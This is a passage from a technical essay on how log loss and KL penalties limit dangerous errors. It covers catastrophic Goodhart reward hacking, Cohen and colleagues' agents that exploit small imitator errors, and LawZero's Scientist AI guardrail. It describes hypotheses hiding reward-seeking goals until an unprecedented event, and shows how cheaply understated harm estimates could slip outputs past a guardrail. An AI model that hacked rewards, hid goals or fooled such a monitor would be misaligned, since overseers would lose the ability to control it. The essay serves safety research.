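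Blending in a fraction ε of an outcome with value F shifts the average of f by ε(F − m) and, by the mixture bound from an earlier section, adds at most −ln(1 − ε) nats to the expected log loss. If f has no upper limit, a large enough F lets a very small ε shift the average by any amount while adding almost nothing to the loss. This holds for every correct distribution, even one in which large values never occur. *Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2021), which studies how to find the option with the highest average payoff, uses the same minimum added loss but admits only distributions with a limit on the average of |f| raised to some fixed power above 1. Without a restriction of this kind, the minimum would be zero.

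Understating the probability of a rare disaster, which adds little to expected log loss, can also shift an average a long way. If an accident has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening and would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 100. A forecaster who reports a chance of one in a million lowers that estimate to 1 and adds only 0.0004 nats to her expected log loss. Someone who uses her forecasts to decide how much to spend on prevention would spend far too little.

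For quantities like these, a low excess log loss puts no useful limit on the error in the average. A limit exists if f is bounded. For example, when f lies between 0 and 1, the error is at most the total probability moved, which is at most √(ε/2) for an excess of ε nats.

### The same question with the divergence reversed

Developers often train a language model further on a reward, which usually comes from a second model that predicts human ratings. To keep the new model close to the original, or base model, they subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence KL(new‖base), which weights each output by how often the new model produces it. Log loss uses the opposite order. If the base model's probabilities were the correct ones, the penalty under log loss would be KL(base‖new).

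A small shift produces the same KL divergence, Δ²/(2σ²), in either order. For a large shift, the distribution with the smallest divergence depends on the order. In the reversed order, it is obtained by multiplying each original probability by e^(λf), for some constant λ, and rescaling the results to sum to 1, which is called exponential tilting. The two orders also give different divergences when a distribution puts more probability on rare, extreme outputs. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used an automated search to find a piece of text to which a reward model gave an unusually high score. Its log probability under the base model, Llama 2-chat, was about −1,340. A policy that behaved like the base model 99% of the time and produced this text the other 1% would have a penalty of 13.35 nats, for a gain in average reward of less than 0.03. Its excess log loss,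 measured against the base model, would be at most 0.01 nats.

The reversed divergence thus heavily penalizes outputs that the base model would almost never produce. Kwa and colleagues asked when this penalty is enough to protect against a faulty reward. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. The answer depends on how fast the chance of a large error falls as its size increases. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this chance falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

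If the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, a policy can have an average reward as high as one likes with a KL penalty as small as one likes. The proof raises the probability of a reward above a high threshold t to c/t, which adds about c or more to the average. The penalty is at most about (c/t) ln(1/r), where r is the original probability of exceeding t. For a heavy tail, ln(1/r) grows more slowly than t, so the penalty shrinks to zero as t increases.

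Suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³. Raising the chance of a reward above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand increases the average reward by at least 10, with a log loss penalty of about 0.02 nats. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000 also increases the average by at least 10, with a penalty of 0.0003 nats. If the reward followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the penalty for raising its average by 10 would be 50 nats.

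When the heavy tail comes from the error rather than the true value, such a policy earns an enormous reward while being no more useful than the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Their theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. They think training that maximises reward minus a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the error and the true value. They expect trouble if developers cap the KL divergence instead, because making the hacked outputs more extreme then brings no extra penalty.

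Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets the true value of the best policy grow without limit. They acknowledge that independence is the weak assumption, and suspect that outputs with high errors tend to be bad in other ways. Earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues had found that optimising a learned reward too far lowers the true reward.

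Kwa and colleagues tested the tails of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The rewards looked light-tailed when the Pythia model scored random text and when Starling scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, but the results were ambiguous when Starling scored random text. These samples provide little evidence about the far tail, where the theorem applies, and a reward computed from a finite set of texts can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Capping the reward also prevents the problem, though a capped reward can be wrong. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would have no reason to avoid losses beyond the cap.

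The distinction between heavy and light tails doesn't matter for log loss. The increase in loss from adding an extreme outcome depends on how much probability it takes from the other outcomes, and how rare the outcome was doesn't affect the upper limit on that increase.

### When an imitator's small errors become an agent's plan

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines training that uses both orders of the KL divergence in turn. A predictor first learns to imitate trusted people by minimizing log loss, which means making KL(people‖imitator) small. Developers then train an agent on a reward while keeping KL(agent‖imitator) below a limit. Neither step ensures that KL(agent‖people) is small.

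Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, and the imitator gives it a 1% chance. That error adds 0.01 nats to the imitator's log loss. An agent that always takes the action has a KL divergence of only ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the people. If the imitator gave the action a one-in-a-million chance, the error would add almost nothing to its log loss, and the agent's divergence from it would still be only 13.8 nats. A limit on divergence from the imitator can therefore allow actions the people would never take, even when the imitator's errors barely affect its log loss.

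Cohen and colleagues prove that more data need not remove the 1%, even for an ideal Bayesian imitator. Their imitator is Solomonoff induction, which assigns prior weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, with more weight on shorter programs. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event happens and then switches to pursuing the reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two, so the ratio of their weights stays the same as in the prior. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program, the second hypothesis has at least about a millionth of the weight of the first, and an agent can pursue the reward from then on with a total penalty of about 14 nats.

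This total doesn't grow with the length of the agent's life or shrink with the number of examples of human behaviour. More experience uses up the simplest unprecedented events, but the complexity of the simplest one that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The argument requires that a short program can describe the event, the reward and the search for a good policy. Cohen and colleagues note that the argument concerns an ideal that no computer can run, but they defend that ideal as a model of very careful and open-minded reasoning.

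In their experiment, an agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained to predict text, wrote the student's. The agent earned more reward when a classifier judged the student's replies to be more positive. Mixtral was also the base model, and the agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on the first few empty lines. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost no more of the budget.

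With a budget of 10 nats, the agent moved the same way but with less success. That budget lets an agent always do roughly what the base model would do once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student with silence, so they infer that the agent was further from real teachers than from the model of them. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent gave empty replies about as often as before and the 20-nat agent gave them more often, although the divergence per token was lower.

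The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian imitator, and although silence happens to score well, its simplicity does not come from maximising reward. Cohen and colleagues also discarded one of their four 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

They don't conclude that another measure of distance would solve the problem. Under a limit on total variation, the agent raises the probability only of actions that maximise the reward, even when the base model copies the trusted people perfectly. A finite KL(agent‖base) at least ensures that the agent never takes an action to which the base model gives zero probability.

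Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator instead. Their "pessimistic" imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never overstates the chance of an action, so a KL budget measured from it is at least as strict as one measured from the people. When the hypotheses differ, the imitator's probabilities sum to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. The imitator's log loss is never lower than the true hypothesis's on any outcome, and it is higher on average wherever the hypotheses differ, so training for low log loss would not produce this imitator. They know of no practical way to compute it for a large model.

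## Would log loss make dangerous errors expensive for a Scientist AI?

The Scientist AI is a proposed system built around a predictor that has no goals. LawZero, an organisation in Montreal, is developing it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a Predictor whose only purpose is to model the world accurately. People could ask it questions directly. It could also act as a guardrail, estimating the chance that an output will cause harm and blocking the output if that chance is too high.

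A guardrail fails if it underestimates the probability of harm. Serious harms are usually unlikely on any one occasion, and log loss penalizes understating the probability of a rare event only slightly. A Predictor trained with log loss could therefore come close to the minimum loss and still underestimate harm enough for the guardrail to let dangerous outputs through.

### How the Predictor and the guardrail work

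A language model trained on raw text learns to write what a person would write. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes a way to avoid this, in which software first turns most sources into records of who said what. In the paper's example, the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The data record only that the claim appeared on the society's website in 2025, which is true. The claim itself is a separate statement, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability from all the evidence. Only measurements, computation results and proven statements enter the data as facts.

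The target for every answer is the Bayesian posterior, with a prior that favours short theories. The posterior can be wrong about the world if the data are poor, but it doesn't depend on what anyone wants to happen. Training must not depend on that either, so developers may not reward a Predictor for the effects of its answers or use those effects to choose between saved copies of it.

Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and if it gives no answer. The guardrail converts both probabilities to log-odds, subtracts the second from the first, and withholds the answer if the difference reaches a threshold. Suppose the posterior probability of harm is 1% with the answer and 0.1% without it. The log-odds are −4.60 and −6.91, so the difference is 2.31. A threshold of 1 would block this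 answer, because it allows an answer to multiply the odds of harm by at most 2.7.

### Hidden agendas pay twice

The posterior averages over many theories, and one of them might explain the data while also encoding a hidden goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that such a theory would be penalized twice. The first penalty is in the prior, where each extra bit needed to describe the goal halves the theory's weight. Ten extra bits cut the weight by a factor of 1,024, and an elaborate plan would need many more.

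The agenda can also lower the theory's weight by making it fit the data less well. The theory's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to the data, which is e to the power of minus its total log loss. If the agenda adds an average of 0.014 nats of log loss per observation over 1,000 relevant observations, the weight falls by a further factor of more than a million. The paper adds that planning uses up computation that the network needs for accurate predictions.

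But log loss penalizes a theory for its agenda only if the agenda affects the theory's predictions of the data. Cohen and colleagues' hypotheses match an honest theory until some unprecedented event, so they have the same log loss as that theory and are penalized only in the prior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls for more research on this threat. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* offers a further defence. If a theory involving a malicious agent did gain a large weight, the posterior would also predict the harm that the agent would do, and the guardrail would block more.

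These arguments concern the exact posterior, which a trained network can only approximate. During training, for example, the network may never encounter a theory that explains the data well. If that theory predicts harm, the network will underestimate the probability of harm, even though no part of it has a hidden goal.

### Dangerous predictors at each level of loss

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* therefore asks how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor before reaching the posterior. It assumes a training objective J that is zero for the posterior and positive for every other predictor. It calls a predictor dangerous if, under the posterior's probabilities, using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering.

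The paper then sorts all possible predictors into loss bands, narrow ranges of J. Before training, a randomly initialised network has some chance of being dangerous, given the band it falls in. R_shell is the largest such chance in any band. Training may favour dangerous predictors within a band, and C_bad is a limit on the factor by which it can raise their share. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad · R_shell

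The proof starts with each band, where the share of dangerous predictors is at most C_bad times its initial value, and so at most C_bad · R_shell. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed that bound either. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. According to the paper, neither number can be computed directly in practice.

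The paper argues that R_shell is small because the harms it considers need many coordinated errors. In its example, a guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 replies to each user, or 10,000 in total. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10^20000 would make all 10,000. The paper presents this figure as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independence.

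The argument for a small C_bad is that training contains no signal about which predictors would cause harm. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if something that does influence it, such as gradient size, were correlated with being dangerous.

### What the errors would cost under log loss

The paper does not give J a specific form. Excess log loss would qualify as J if every question had some weight in training. Scoring the Predictor only on observed statements would not be enough, because nobody observes most of the facts to which it must assign probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes training the network partly on synthetic data that a separate model generates from its theories of the world. If that model sampled outcomes according to their posterior probabilities, the posterior would minimize expected log loss on those outcomes.

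The table shows the log loss penalty that several errors would incur in the guardrail example, where the posterior probabilities of harm are 0.1% and 1% and the threshold is 1.

| Reported harm if silent | Reported harm if released | Difference in log-odds | Guardrail's decision | Price of both reports (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.31 | withhold | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 | release | 0.0141 |
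| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.99 | release | 0.0058 |
| 0.38% | 1% | 0.97 | release | 0.0015 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2.30 | withhold | 0.0155 |

In the second row, the Predictor reports a 1% chance of harm as 0.1%, which adds 0.014 nats to the expected log loss on each such question. The 2026 paper requires questions about harm to have at least some minimum weight in training but doesn't specify that minimum. If questions like this one carry 1% of the weight, making this error on all of them raises J by only 0.00014. If every training question were about a fair coin, reporting 49.2% each time would raise J by about the same amount.

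Exaggerating the danger of staying silent, as in the fourth row, also gets an answer past the guardrail but adds less log loss. Overstating a risk usually adds more log loss than understating it, but here the risk of silence is only a tenth of the risk of answering. Checking the Predictor only for understated harms would miss this error. In the last row, both reports are too low by a factor of ten. This adds more log loss than any other error in the table, but it doesn't change the guardrail's decision because the two errors cancel in the difference.

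### Epistemic caution

The Predictor is also meant to avoid confidence that the posterior does not support, a property the paper calls epistemic caution. For a chosen level ρ, the Predictor breaches this if it reports a probability above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior is below 1 − ρ, or below ρ/2 when the posterior is above ρ. At ρ = 0.1, the borderline case is a report of 95% when the posterior is 90%, which adds 0.021 nats to the expected log loss.

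The paper proves that breaches become vanishingly rare as training continues, assuming the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask. Log loss would also limit how common breaches are before convergence. Every breach adds at least as much excess loss as a borderline breach, so the share of questions with breaches is at most the average excess loss divided by the excess loss of a borderline breach.

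| Level ρ | Borderline breach | Price (nats) | Largest share of breaches at an average excess of 0.0001 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% when the posterior is 90% | 0.0207 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 99.5% when the posterior is 99% | 0.0019 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 99.95% when the posterior is 99.9% | 0.00019 | 52% |

The limit is useful for moderate probabilities and weak for extreme ones. Reporting a 1% chance of harm as 0.1% isn't a breach at ρ = 0.1, because a low report then counts as a breach only if the posterior is above 10%. It is a breach only for ρ between 0.002 and 0.01, where log loss allows far more breaches.

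### Flat directions

An appendix to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* explains why dangerous predictors might be rare within a band. In the simplest version of the argument, the predictors in a band form a sphere around the posterior, with one dimension for each question. A predictor is dangerous if an unusually large share of its squared error falls on the questions that matter for the harm. If 10,000 out of a million questions matter, a random predictor has about 1% of its squared error on them. By the paper's formula, the chance that it has 2% or more is at most one in 10^850.

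This extreme rarity depends on errors spreading evenly over the questions. According to the paper's Remark B.4, the rarity can disappear if harmful errors lie along flat directions of the loss, where a predictor can change a lot with little effect on its loss. If a typical predictor already had 2% of its squared error on the harm questions, the formula would give no protection against that share.

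Log loss has flat directions of this kind, because an error of a given size in log-odds adds less loss when the event is rare. The guardrail compares log-odds, so these errors matter to it. For the same added loss, the log-odds of a 0.1% risk can be off by about 16 times as much as those of a 50% risk. The band is therefore stretched along the rare harms, whereas it would be a sphere if all questions were equally sensitive. Suppose the 10,000 harm questions each have a posterior of 0.1%, all the others have a posterior of 50%, and predictors are spread evenly through the band in log-odds. For small errors, about 72% of the squared error in log-odds would then fall on the harm questions, instead of the 1% expected with equal sensitivity. Giving those questions less weight in training would stretch the band further.

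Large errors on these questions need not be dangerous, because some estimates may be too high and others too low. If each of the 10,000 harm estimates were equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, the chance that all were too low would be about one in 10^3010. So the band can be very flat in these directions and still contain very few predictors that understate every harm.

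### One cause for many errors

A neural network answers all its questions with the same weights, so its errors are unlikely to be independent. An offset could lower every estimated probability of harm from a released answer by 2.3 in log-odds, which turns 1% into 0.1%. If one predictor in 100 had this offset, one in 100 would make all 10,000 errors in the chatbot example, whereas if the errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, only one in 10^20000 would make them all. Shifting every estimate by the same amount in log-odds also adds close to the least log loss possible for a given change in the average estimate over many questions.

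The offset would have to affect the estimates for released answers but not those for silence, since an equal offset in both would cancel. This would happen if the Predictor generally underrated how much its answers affect the world. Its training data can't correct this directly, because they don't include the consequences of answers it hasn't given yet. The paper relies instead on causal laws learned from past events, and suggests adding artificial examples in which a prediction changes the outcome.

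According to the paper, coordinated errors should cause contradictions, for instance between the answers to two phrasings of the same question, and training would penalise these contradictions. That would help against a Predictor that understated harm only in selected cases. An offset that applied equally to every phrasing would not cause contradictions between phrasings, though it might conflict with the Predictor's other predictions about the effects of advice.

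The theorem defines danger by its effects, so it covers any offset that causes enough harm, whether the offset is accidental or comes from a hidden goal. LawZero describes the paper's scope more narrowly, saying that it addresses the risk that the Predictor develops hidden goals and excludes one-off honest mistakes. A harmful accidental offset could, though, make R_shell much larger than the chatbot example suggests.

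### Why cheap errors could still be rare

The theorem can still hold when dangerous errors add little to the loss, because it compares predictors with the same loss. It requires dangerous predictors to be a small share of each loss band, which can be true even in the bands closest to the minimum. But the small penalty weakens another claim in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, that the constraints making the Predictor accurate also heavily penalize coordinated deception. If safety questions have a small weight, understating every 1% probability of harm tenfold adds almost nothing to the log loss. The argument then has to rest on the rarity of dangerous predictors and the absence of any push towards harm.

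Training with log loss moves each answer towards its posterior probability, so the loss itself does not push towards harm. When one offset makes thousands of estimates too low, training on any of those questions raises it. An error simple enough to arise from one cause may therefore also be simple for training to remove. With 1% of the weight on these questions, however, their combined effect is weak. Raising the offset by 0.1 would at first lower J by only about 0.000009. Questions about other subjects could outweigh this effect if they used the same part of the network and training on them lowered the offset.

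A test aimed at this error could detect it quickly, but somebody would have to run it on harm questions separately. With an expected difference of 0.014 nats per question, about 210 simulated outcomes would favour the posterior over the faulty estimates by 20 to 1 on average. Over 10,000 independent outcomes, the expected difference would be about 140 nats.

### Making dangerous errors cost more

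Developers could also give safety questions more weight. If these carried half the weight instead of 1%, reporting every 1% harm as 0.1% would raise J by 0.007 instead of 0.00014. This would not move the minimum, but it would leave less weight for everything else and help less with rarer harms. If J were 0.001, the average penalty on safety questions could be at most 0.002 nats. That rules out understating all 1% harms tenfold, but it doesn't rule out doing the same for all 0.1% harms, because that would add only 0.0014 nats per question.

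Giving more weight to the answer "yes", by contrast, would change which probability is best to report. If every harm that occurred counted ten times, the best report for a 1% harm would be 9.2%. The guardrail would be more cautious, but the posterior would no longer minimise the objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly says that a classifier trained on log loss has no goal, but one that artificially counts one class double has a preference.

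Training could also include questions about the steps that lead to a harm. The Scientist AI has an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to assign probabilities to. Suppose a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance because it requires six steps, each with a 10% chance once the previous ones have happened. If training includes only the question about the disaster, understating its probability tenfold adds 0.0000014 nats to the expected loss. To get the same answer from the six steps, the Predictor would have to report about 6.8% for each, which would add 0.042 nats in total, about 30,000 times as much. This works only if training includes questions about the later steps in situations where the earlier ones have already happened, and those situations are rare.

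A different objective J could also penalize dangerous errors more. Under log loss, reporting a 1% chance of harm as 0.1% gets a smaller penalty than reporting 60% for a fair coin. If J were the squared error in log-odds, the penalty for the harm error would be more than 30 times the penalty for the coin error. Developers can't compute that objective from outcomes alone, because it requires the posterior probability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests GFlowNets, methods that train a network to match a distribution whose relative probabilities the developers can calculate, so developers could use something other than log loss on sampled outcomes.

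None of these changes would help if the honest posterior itself allowed the harm. Many answers can each raise the risk by less than the guardrail's threshold but raise it substantially together. If each of 10,000 answers raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.001 and the effects simply added, a one-in-a-million risk would grow to about 2% with no excess loss. The 2026 paper therefore has to assume separately that the posterior is safe behind the guardrail over a whole period of use. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

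The paper proposes to test its claim that dangerous predictors are rare by searching for them within narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute a small R_shell, but finding none would not prove it. Researchers could start with shared offsets, lowering a trained Predictor's estimates of harm from released answers by the same amount and measuring how far J rises. This would first require a trained Predictor. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA, which LawZero described as essential for training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale.
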